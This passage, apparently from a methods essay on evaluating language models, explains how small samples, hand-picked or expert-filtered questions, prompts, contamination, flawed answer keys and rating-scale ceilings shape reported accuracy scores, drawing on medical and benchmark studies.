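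The correlation therefore has to come from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this approach on benchmarks where models made many mistakes. One of them generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates gave only as much information as about 13 independent ones.

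Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.03. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict, usually within 3%, how much the spread of a typical new system's score would change if the tasks were concentrated on a few projects. When all 40 tasks came from one project, a bootstrap that resampled whole projects never produced an interval containing the true score, because it had only one project to resample.

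Qiu's correlations are for one model on related problems, and those between different models on the same question could differ a lot. An evaluator with no better information can report the bound for ρ = 1, which here means treating the ten questions as ten tests.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly raises the same issue. If each of N questions gets k responses, the effective n is Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can never exceed N/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, asking ten questions five times each gives 50 responses worth about 17 independent ones, and further repetition could never raise that above 20. Indeed derives the same limit and finds that the benefit of repetition varies greatly, because the correlation between repeated results ranged from about 0 to 0.9 in its comparison of two ways of prompting models on mathematics and biology questions. Adding new questions increases the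 effective n without this limit, provided they resemble the ones people ask.

### Errors per response and errors per claim

A long response makes many claims, and an evaluator can count errors in either unit. Suppose that each of the 30 responses in the invented study makes 20 scientific claims. The raters have then checked 600 claims and found no errors, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% per claim. This sounds far better than 9.5% per response, but it is the same evidence. If each claim is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the share of responses with at least one error is

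p = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰

and with q = 0.5% this is 9.5%. An evaluator could truthfully report that at least 99.5% of claims are correct or that nearly one response in ten may contain an error.

The bound per claim also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the text. "Metformin lowers blood glucose mainly by reducing glucose production in the liver" could count as one claim or two. Splitting every claim in two would give 1,200 claims and lower the bound to 0.25% without any new checking.

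The claims in a response are also not usually independent. A model that confuses two drugs may get the dose, the side effects and the interactions wrong in the same answer. With 20 claims per response and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 600 claims give only as much information as about 207 independent ones, and the bound per claim rises to 1.4%. If the claims in a response were always right or wrong together, the bound per claim would be 9.5%. The bound per response is 9.5% however the errors cluster within responses, as long as the responses are independent of each other.

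Counting the responses that contain an error puts models that write longer answers at a disadvantage. If 0.5% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, about 5% of responses with ten claims contain an error, compared with 18% of responses with 40 claims. Someone who follows a whole answer about a new medicine needs to know the error rate per response, while the rate per claim is more useful to someone looking up a single fact.

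## How do the choice of questions and the prompt raise scores?

An upper bound on the error rate covers only questions like those in the study, asked in the same way. Over everything that people ask, a model's error rate is a weighted average:

overall error rate = (share of kind A × error rate on A) + (share of kind B × error rate on B) + …

Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of general questions about a disease wrong and 50% of questions about local services and prices. For users who ask a local question 5% of the time, the overall error rate is 3.5%. For users who do so 30% of the time, it is 15.7%. A researcher who left out the local questions would measure about 1% for both groups. Even a random sample of 24 questions from the first group would include no local ones 29% of the time.

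Most researchers choose their questions by hand, and several common choices make high scores more likely.

### Common questions

Many evaluators use frequently asked questions, which models tend to answer well. For example, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven well-known myths. All three models consistently rejected the myths, and medical experts gave their answers high ratings for accuracy. The paper's conclusion covers only widely documented myths.

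*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 evaluations, including one in which accuracy was 92% on informal questions of the sort people post on social media and 69% on formal questions about clinical guidelines. The review suggests that training data contain more lay information than specialist knowledge. Guideline questions may also demand more exact answers, which would lower the score even if the model knew both subjects equally well.

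Scores can also differ greatly between questions about the same patient. In another of the reviewed studies, GPT-4o chose an appropriate antibiotic in all seven real cases but got the isolation precautions wrong in five. If the researchers had asked only about antibiotics, they would have reported a perfect score, although with seven cases the upper bound on the error rate would still have been 34.8%. In a comparison of 14 models, the models chose the right antibiotic in 30% to 100% of cases but the right dose and duration in 0% to 92%.

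### Twenty-four questions about autism

*LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as sources of information for families in Saudi Arabia. The researchers collected 48 possible questions from healthcare providers, autism societies' brochures and advocacy websites. Two senior paediatricians and a group of nurses ranked the questions by frequency and clinical importance. The researchers kept the top 25 and reduced them to 24 after discussion. No parents took part in the selection.

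In April and May 2025, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and DeepSeek-V3 each question once, in English and in a new chat. They turned off web search where they could. Two paediatricians and a specialist in autism education then scored the 72 responses without being told which model had written them. On the three-point accuracy scale, a 3 meant "completely correct, clear, and concise".

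| Model | Mean accuracy (1–3) | Standard deviation | Lowest score on a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.96 | 0.20 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 2.79 | 0.51 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 0.47 | 1.67 |

The only significant difference was that Gemini scored higher than DeepSeek. The errors clustered on three questions: how common autism is in Saudi Arabia, the genetic risk within a family, and the cost of treatment. Akhund and colleagues attribute this to training data that represent Western countries better and to costs and services that vary from place to place. They doubt that better prompts alone would solve the problem and recommend giving the models access to local guidelines and health ministry data.

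What would the scores have been without those three questions? The published figures allow a partial answer. The raters gave identical marks on every question for Gemini and ChatGPT, so each question has a single whole-number score. Gemini's mean and standard deviation then require 23 threes and one 2. ChatGPT's require 20 threes, three 2s and one 1. (The paper also speaks of a systematic failure by all three models on all three questions, but this can't be right for Gemini, which lost only one point.)

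If the one point Gemini lost was on one of the three questions, as the clustering suggests, it would have scored 3.00 ± 0.00, with zero variance, on the other 21. ChatGPT fell short on four questions, so at least one imperfect score would have remained and its mean would have been at most 2.95. DeepSeek's would have been at most 2.78. Saudi parents could not have learned from Gemini's perfect score on the shorter list how it handles local facts.

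### Questions that experts have filtered

Some researchers ask only questions on which specialists agree. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on bone stress injuries, such as stress fractures in runners. They based ten questions on statements that had reached high levels of agreement in an international consensus study. Every chatbot had a median accuracy of 4 out of 5, with no significant differences between them.

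Choosing questions with agreed answers gives raters a clear standard, but it leaves out the questions that divide specialists. For example, agreement in the consensus study was only 50% on whether a runner may ever run with some pain during rehabilitation. A good answer would describe the disagreement, and a chatbot that stated one side as settled fact would be overclaiming. The ten questions cannot show how often that happens because they all have agreed answers.

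Experts also tend to write clear, complete questions. A patient might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" An expert would probably write, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" The expert's version tests whether the model can identify a dangerous interaction, but it no longer tests whether the model will request the name of the tablets, which a model could fail to do even if its pharmacology is correct.

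Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations, 21 of which used invented or selected cases. They warn that this may overestimate performance, because such cases avoid the ambiguity and missing records of ordinary practice. Missing information made a large difference in one study of real hospital notes, in which a model had to identify bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. When the model had only parts of the patient's chart, its specificity was 35%, meaning it correctly ruled out about a third of the cases without such an infection. Specificity rose to 75% when the researchers supplied the missing parts.

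### Instructions and source text

A prompt can also contain much of the answer. If a user pastes in a guideline and asks for an explanation, the model has to understand the text and reproduce it faithfully, but does not need to know the guideline beforehand.

In *Monitoring AI-generated English research texts*, Zhao, Chen and Bai (2026) studied how much detailed instructions help when the model already has a source. Each of 73 students of agriculture, forestry and related subjects used the Chinese chatbot Doubao to write two English paragraphs from the same Chinese research material, one with a general prompt and one with a source-constrained prompt. Both prompts asked for an academic paragraph of 170 to 210 words. The source-constrained prompt also included a list of technical terms and told Doubao to preserve the terms, variables, units, direction of the results and strength of the causal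 claims. Three experts rated the paragraphs from 1 to 7 without knowing which prompt had produced them, and two coders counted the terminology errors.

| Measure | General prompt | Source-constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology rating | 3.89 | 4.73 |
| Fidelity to the source | 3.94 | 4.80 |
| Organisation of the paragraph | 4.48 | 4.61 |
| Terminology errors per text | 2.42 | 1.10 |

The constraints clearly improved terminology and fidelity, but the difference in organisation was not significant. The students always used the general prompt first, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. The order probably had little effect on the texts themselves, because each paragraph came from a new conversation and nobody edited it.

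The second prompt did improve the paragraphs, which contained fewer than half as many terminology errors, though still about one each on average. But that prompt included warnings about many of the faults the experts would look for, such as wrong units and unsupported causal claims. It also included the list of terms, which a user who does not already know the subject could not write. The higher rating therefore applies to Doubao with expert help, and someone who simply asks it a question may not get the same benefit.

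Both prompts came with the Chinese material, so the study does not show how Doubao would have done without a source. A source would probably improve the answers, and it would also make them easier to score because raters could check each claim against it. But raters would then be checking fidelity to the source, which is the same as scientific correctness only if the source is right.

Small choices of wording can affect scores too. In the autism study, Akhund and colleagues prompted the models for an answer that "a common person can understand", and their accuracy scale rewarded clarity. They also described the child in the prompt as "possibly suffering from autism". Raters scored how respectfully each response described autism, and their instructions gave "suffering from autism" as an example of language that should get the lowest mark. All three models averaged between 2.1 and 2.2 out of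 3 on this criterion. Akhund and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have influenced the responses.

### One turn, one response

In the autism study, each conversation ended after the first answer, so a perfect score is no evidence of how a model handles follow-ups. Real users often ask what a term means, mention another illness, or say that their doctor told them something different. A follow-up can give a model the chance to correct itself, and Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a study of pneumonia guidelines in which OpenAI's o1 did so effectively. A user's objection can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

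The first answer can vary, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. To measure this, Gandini and colleagues had three people ask each of the five chatbots nine more questions, using separate devices and either new accounts or private browser windows. Two reviewers then compared the three answers to each question. They gave a 3 if the content was nearly identical, a 2 if it varied slightly and a 1 if it differed substantially.

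These scores measure how similar the answers were, so three identical wrong answers would get a 3. ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.56, Perplexity and Gemini 2.5 both 2.22, Claude 2.17 and Microsoft Copilot 1.89. The average was 2.03 for questions on which the specialists had not reached consensus and 2.30 for the others. Another researcher who asked the same questions in the same week could therefore have had noticeably different text to rate.

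If a model answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, a single response will probably look perfect. If someone asks three times and keeps the best answer, the error will show only 0.8% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Most studies in the infectious-disease review asked each question only once, and the review raises the possibility that some researchers reported their best responses. In the autism study, the researchers kept the first response and did not regenerate any.

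### Questions already in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions and their answers. The model can then score well by recalling the answers but do worse on questions it has not seen. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, largely avoided this by writing new questions, since no public set existed for life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. They warn that nobody can rule out contamination in future tests, because most companies do not disclose their training data.

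If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that gets 80% of new questions right will score 90% on a test if it has memorised the answers to half of it. Memorisation also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. Suppose a model answers 30 questions correctly, but 20 of them were in its training data with their answers. Only ten responses then test how it handles new questions, and the upper bound on its error rate for such questions rises from 9.5% to 25.9%.

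Contamination is harder to define for patients' questions. Some of the autism questions came from website FAQ pages, which may well have been in a model's training data. A correct memorised answer still helps a parent who asks one of those questions. Memorisation becomes a problem when an evaluator takes the score as evidence about less familiar questions.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark's answer key can contain mistakes, and then 100% is no longer the best possible result. If the key is wrong on five of 100 multiple-choice questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 100% has given the same five wrong answers as the key.

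A model is unlikely to match all five wrong keys by chance. Suppose that a model chooses the truly correct option 90% of the time on these questions and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. Its chance of matching the wrong key is 0.1 / 3, or about 3.3%, on each question, and about 1 in 24 million on all five. A model that has memorised the key will match all five, so the perfect score suggests that the model, or something it learned from, had access to the key.

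A model can match some errors in the answer key without having seen the benchmark. The person who wrote the key may have believed a common misconception that also appears in textbooks, such as the old claim that different parts of the tongue detect different tastes. A clerical slip, such as a B where the author meant C, is much stronger evidence of memorisation, because no textbook would contain the same slip. An evaluator can also reorder the options and check whether the model still picks the letter in the key.

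In some fields, experts cannot agree on an answer key. Donaldson and colleagues cite estimates of greenhouse gas emissions from bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes and what they assume about soil. A model could give a defensible figure and still lose marks because the key was based on different assumptions. This is one reason Donaldson and colleagues relied on expert reviewers.

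### Tests that found many errors

Other evaluations have produced scores far from perfect. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, an audit in *BMJ Open*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Two experts on each subject rated the responses, and they judged 30% of the 250 somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

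"Problematic" is a broader category than "wrong". The publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic response as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts paid particular attention to false balance, where a response treats scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible.

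Donaldson and colleagues tested eleven LLMs on 22 life-cycle assessment tasks, without web search or supplied documents. Seventeen practitioners, who each reported at least five years of experience, reviewed the responses without knowing which model had written them. They found inaccurate or misleading information in 37.2% of responses. The rate ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison may be unfair to DeepSeek-R1 because the survey showed its reasoning and final answer as one continuous text.

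### Why the results differ so much

Harder questions explain part of the contrast, and the best evidence comes from within the *BMJ Open* audit. The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality (p = 0.566), but their answers were much better on vaccines and cancer than on nutrition and athletic performance. Different experts rated each subject, so stricter raters could account for some of that difference. The audit also used both closed questions, which often had one correct answer, and open ones, which typically asked for a list. Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses, and stricter raters are a less likely explanation for that difference. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad, and a question about which supplements or clinics to choose may lead it to recommend things that do not work.

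People do not usually try to lead a chatbot astray, and the researchers cautioned, according to BMJ Group, that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The audit's 49.6% comes from difficult questions in areas full of misinformation, and Gemini's 2.96 comes from mostly general questions about autism, so neither figure is an error rate for health questions as a whole.

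Model age explains little of the contrast between these studies. The autism study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is older than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that had a quarter of its responses flagged in the life-cycle test. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders marked no answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 as incorrect, although both models are older still. Age does matter when applying the results now, because current models are far more capable than those of early 2025 and would probably do better on both of the difficult tests.

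The remaining explanation is stricter grading, which probably had a large effect in the life-cycle test. The 37.2% comes from a yes-or-no question, so one flaw was enough to get a long and otherwise good response flagged. Donaldson and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that about one in five answers contained factual errors. If so, many of the flagged responses must have been misleading in some other way. In a trial of the survey, reviewers said they might flag an accurate answer because of its explanation or formatting. Full marks were also harder to get on the separate four-point accuracy scale, where a 3 meant "good" and a 4 meant "expert / better than human". The models averaged between 2.1 and 2.8 on that scale.

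Counting every autism response that scored below 3 as flawed puts those scores into roughly the same yes-or-no form. Gemini then has one flawed response in 24, or 4%, and ChatGPT has four, or 17%. ChatGPT's rate is close to the one in five for factual errors in the life-cycle test, and less than half of the 37.2%. The comparison is rough because some responses may have lost marks for unclear writing, and the life-cycle test had only about 15 reviews per model. But it suggests that a good part of the apparent gap between a nearly perfect model and an unreliable one can come from how the researchers count.

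## Why can perfect scores not rank models?

Even if all 30 responses in the invented study are correct and the raters missed no errors, the three models could still differ in the quality of their correct answers and in how well they would do on harder questions. The scores cannot show either difference because every response got the highest possible score.

### Quality above the top of the scale

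A ceiling works like a cut-off. If quality is measured on a scale that continues past 5, then

recorded score = the smaller of the true quality and 5

If the three models' answers to a question have true qualities of 5.2, 6 and 7.5, the raters record three 5s. Any other values above 5 would give the same result, so nobody can infer the order of the models from the scores.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, distinguish maximum scores that are true values from maximum scores that stand in for higher ones. A similar distinction applies to correctness ratings. A 5 is a true value if the researcher only wants to know whether a response contains an error, since a response without errors cannot become more correct. But it is a cut-off if the researcher wants to know how well a model explains science, because extra precision and depth can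 no longer raise the score.

A ceiling distorts comparisons even when only some scores are perfect. Wang and Li simulated 100 people taking two tests with a medium-sized true difference between the average scores. An ordinary comparison of averages underestimated this difference by 15% when 10% of the scores on the first test were at the maximum, and by 39% when 30% were. A ceiling can also create a difference that does not exist. When the two tests had the same true average but scores on the second were more spread out, the ceiling lowered the second test's recorded average more. With 30% of first-test scores at the maximum, 46% of t-tests showed a significant difference, instead of the expected 5%.

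The Tobit model corrects for this by treating a maximum score as "at least this much". Wang and Li applied it to a memory test in which 96 young adults had to recall 12 words. A third of them recalled all 12 on one occasion, and 42% did so on another. The ordinary t-test estimated an improvement of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model estimated 0.38 words (p = 0.045).

This correction cannot work for the invented study. The Tobit model estimates what lies above the cut-off using the scores below it and an assumption about the shape of the whole distribution, usually a bell curve. If every score is a 5, there are no scores below the cut-off to use.

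### What significance tests do with identical scores

To compare two models that answered the same questions, a paired t-test takes the difference between their scores on each question and calculates

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

In the invented study, all the differences are 0, so their mean and standard deviation are also 0. The t statistic is therefore 0/0, which is undefined.

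Rank tests have the same problem, although they use only the order of the scores. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test discards questions on which two models tie, which here leaves none. The Friedman test ranks all three models on each question. Because the models always tie, each gets the average rank of 2 every time, and the tie-corrected formula again gives 0/0. A permutation test shuffles the models' names to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the real one. This test does give a result, p = 1, because shuffling identical scores changes nothing.

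*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result means only that a study lacks evidence of a difference. Even a p-value of 1 therefore does not prove that the models are equal, because the study may have been unable to detect how they differ.

Two models whose scores do not differ significantly are not necessarily equal. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models* (Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues, 2025), 16 experts graded five models from 0 to 10 on questions about extracting useful compounds from farm by-products. Scores were well below the maximum, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaging 8.41, Gemini 7.73 and ChatGPT-4o 7.60. Gemini did not differ significantly from either Claude (p = 0.38) or ChatGPT, but Claude scored significantly higher than ChatGPT. If "no significant difference" meant "equal", Claude and ChatGPT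 would both equal Gemini, so Claude could not have scored higher than ChatGPT.

### What it takes to show that two models are equivalent

An equivalence test checks whether any difference between two models is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version, which uses two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test must then rule out that model A is better by at least that margin, and the other must rule out that model B is better by at least that margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

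Suppose the margin is 0.2 points and two models differ by 0.05 points in a large study. If the standard error is 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the models count as equivalent. If the standard error is 0.12, the interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, and the result is inconclusive.

This interval, like the textbook error bars, has no width when scores are perfect, so the test would declare two models equivalent after three questions. Exact probabilities again solve the problem. If one model's error rate is higher than the other's by δ, its error rate is at least δ, so the chance that both models answer all n independent questions correctly is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this falls below 5% at n = 59. Two models with perfect scores on the same ten questions could still have error rates that differ by almost 26 points.

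Even a large study of this kind would show only that the models have similar error rates on similar questions, not that their explanations are equally good. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated ratings on a five-step scale for two groups whose true quality always differed by the same amount. As both groups moved towards the top of the scale, the difference between their average ratings shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed. T-tests and rank tests stopped detecting the difference, and the equivalence test wrongly supported the conclusion that the groups were equal.

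### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams, explains why easy questions cannot separate strong models. In a common version, the chance P of a right answer depends on the ability of the model (θ), the difficulty of the question (b), and how sharply the question distinguishes between abilities (a):

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, but never reaches it.

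If two models with abilities of 4 and 6 answer ten questions with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, their error rates are 1.8% and 0.25%. The weaker model makes about seven times as many mistakes, yet it still gets all ten questions right 83% of the time, compared with 98% for the stronger model. The stronger model outscores the weaker one in only 16% of such tests. If the questions had difficulty 5 instead, the weaker model would get 27% of them right and the stronger one 73%, and the stronger model would score higher in 98% of ten-question tests.

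The theory also measures how much a question reveals about ability. This is called the item information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which applies the theory to LLM evaluation, notes that information is highest when P is 0.5 and approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 / √(total information from all the questions).

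| | Ability 4 | Ability 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Information per question at difficulty 0 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Standard error after ten such questions | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Information per question at difficulty 5 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Standard error after ten such questions | 0.7 | 0.7 |

One question at difficulty 5 gives as much information about the stronger model as 80 questions at difficulty 0. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that, by the usual estimate, a large fraction of the questions in real LLM benchmarks carried almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models.

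How well an exam distinguishes test takers depends on their ability, so an exam can rank people well but LLMs poorly. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tested models on official Vietnamese school exams under the official marking rules. Students averaged at most 7.7 out of 10 on each of 18 exams, but the strongest models got full marks on eight of them.

The usual ability estimate is also infinite for every model with a perfect score. The usual method chooses the ability that makes the observed answers most likely, and the chance of ten right answers keeps rising with ability. It is 83% at ability 4, 98% at ability 6 and 99.95% at ability 10. A Bayesian calculation gives a finite estimate, but its value depends mostly on the prior.

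A perfect score does set a lower limit on ability. A model with an ability below about 1.05 would answer all ten questions correctly less than 5% of the time. This limit is the 25.9% upper bound on the error rate, converted to the ability scale.

A single number for ability is a simplification, because a model can be strong in genetics and weak in pharmacology. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one of them made up of expert-level science questions. Even among the best models, all with accuracy above 60%, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. So two models that tie on easy questions may have no single correct ranking on harder ones, because which model does better could depend on the topic.

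### How a rating scale creates a ceiling

A rating scale with few steps gives the same score to answers of different quality, and if the criteria for the top score are easy to meet, most good answers receive it.

Surveys of people show that the number of steps on a scale affects how many respondents choose the top one. *Designing questionnaires* compared answers to the same healthcare questions on a labelled scale and a 0-to-10 scale. On one question with three labels, 80% of respondents chose the best label, but only 48% chose a 10. On a question with four labels, the figures were much closer, with 73% choosing the best label and 67% choosing a 10.

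Adding a step or two to a rating scale may not remove ceiling effects. *End-of-life practices in Danish ICUs*, a questionnaire about intensive care, replaced scales of four or five options with scales of six. The share of questions on which more than half of the respondents chose the top option fell from 25% to 10%. But 45% of the questions in the main survey still had a ceiling effect, meaning that more than 15% of respondents chose the top option. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* also uses this common threshold.

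Adding steps to a rating scale helps rank models only if the new steps divide the answers that now share the top score. If a 5 means "completely correct", half points between 1 and 5 will not separate two completely correct answers, and neither will a scale from 0 to 100 on which 100 means "completely correct". A more demanding top score, such as "correct, states the size of the effect and says which patients it applies to", could separate them. But the scale would then measure more than correctness, so a researcher who wants to keep correctness separate would have to score the additions as another criterion.

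Ratings of LLMs often far exceed the 15% mark. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) asked three chatbots 30 questions about recovery from an operation that joins vertebrae in the lower back. Three neurosurgeons rated the 90 responses without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of their 270 accuracy ratings, 76.7% were 4s, the highest score on the four-point scale, defined as "fully correct and medically appropriate".

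| Chatbot | Accuracy (1–4) | Completeness (1–4) | Quality (4–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 3.76 | 3.80 | 15.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.69 | 3.60 | 14.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.84 | 3.81 | 15.03 |

The chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.158), but they did in quality, the sum of the ratings for clarity, completeness, relevance and safety (p = 0.012 after correction for testing six criteria). Gemini scored lower on quality than the other two. A response gets the maximum of 16 only if it has full marks on all four criteria, so responses are less likely to reach the maximum on the sum than on any single criterion.

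The number of steps on the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because completeness ratings also separated Gemini from the others on a four-point scale. The chatbots may have differed less in accuracy than in completeness. Kara and Işık estimate that, with 30 questions, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation between two chatbots, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They advise caution about the accuracy comparison because of the ceiling, which probably also made the ratings less reliable.

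In the study, Gemini and Claude both scored 4.00 ± 0.00 for accuracy on four questions about medication and general condition. ChatGPT averaged 3.75, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). Even when all four responses are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for such questions is 52.7%.

The 16 experts in the study by Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues did separate some of the five models, with average scores between 7.15 and 8.41 out of 10. (The paper's text and table differ on whether Llama 3.1 or Mistral Large 2 came last.) The scale had eleven steps, but the grading criteria and the questions also helped separate the models. Each grade also covered depth, relevance and clarity, so a correct but shallow answer could lose marks. Some questions were demanding. One asked for a case study, and ChatGPT lost marks for summarising the literature without giving a concrete example.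 The models also date from August 2024, and current ones would probably score closer to 10.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

When a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models, researchers call it saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a definition with two conditions: the top models' scores do not differ reliably, and they are close to the highest level that any model has reached. To measure saturation in 60 benchmarks, the researchers took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by its standard error. They converted the result R into an index:

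saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. If all five have perfect scores, R is again 0/0, so Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the index 1.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The count depends on the sample size used in the formula, which the researchers set to the square root of the number of questions to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. Other choices kept the benchmarks in much the same order but moved most of them into a different one of the study's five bands. Studies also define saturation differently. Desai and colleagues, for instance, call a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range.

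Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Requiring open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation either.

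Models can also tie well below the maximum. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks and did not differ significantly. Errors in the benchmark's tests were larger than the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. For the median system, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that the original tests had passed. More tasks or better tests might separate these systems, even if the tasks were no harder.

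### Credit above the pass mark

Dong and colleagues show that changing how a saturated benchmark is scored can sometimes separate models without the usual move to a harder one. They re-scored existing results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. With the official scores, statistical tests divided the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers counted only whether a model matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single group.

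Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level split the top ten newer models into two groups, but 73% of the newer models and 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every contest. In item response theory terms, a pass mark is informative only about models whose ability is close to it.

Partial credit for solutions below the human median did not help, because the best models were already above it. What did help was credit for how far they exceeded it:

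score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

Here the baseline is a weak result and the reference is the human standard. Dong and colleagues set negative scores to 0 and cap scores at 3. With a baseline of 100 points and a reference of 200, a result of 200 scores 1 and a result of 400 scores 2. Under pass/fail scoring, both would count as equal.

They also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, after changing each test to print the quantity it normally compares with a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. In one task, speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude and 1.3-fold for the other two. With only three attempts per task, the evidence for an overall ranking was weak.

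On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests, pass/fail results already separated the leading models, and graded credit separated them slightly less well. Graded credit also needs a suitable quantity to measure, which only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have. A scientific explanation has no equivalent of speed. Raters could count how many points from a detailed reference answer it covers, but that would measure completeness rather than correctness.

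Another option is to compare correct answers with each other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with LLM judges, which saw only records of tasks that models had solved correctly. The researchers used the judgments to predict how able the models would prove on harder tasks. Accuracy was no help, since every model had solved everything the judges saw, so the baseline prediction was the average ability of earlier models. Judging the records in pairs reduced the squared error to less than a fifth of the baseline's. Scoring each record separately did not do significantly better than the baseline. (Automated scores can bunch at the top of a scale just as human ones do.)

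Pairwise judging may work less well for ordinary chatbot answers, because the judges saw the models' reasoning as well as their answers. Hiding the reasoning more than tripled the error on science questions. When the researchers repeated the test on earlier periods, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases in mathematics and science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a new way.

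### When a ceiling does no harm

A ceiling on scores makes models hard to rank, but some evaluators only need to know whether a model meets a fixed standard. Suppose a hospital requires that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's answers about wound care contain an error. If competent raters find no errors in 300 independent answers to wound-care questions, the chatbot has met the standard with 95% confidence, and the hospital does not need to know whether another chatbot would have explained things more elegantly. Akhtar and colleagues also regard saturation as desirable when a valid benchmark shows that models have mastered a task.

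If several models meet the standard, the hospital can choose between them on other grounds, such as readability or cost. Kara and Işık found that Gemini's answers were the easiest to read but the least complete. Dong and colleagues found that the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among systems that tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

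## What does perfect agreement between raters show?

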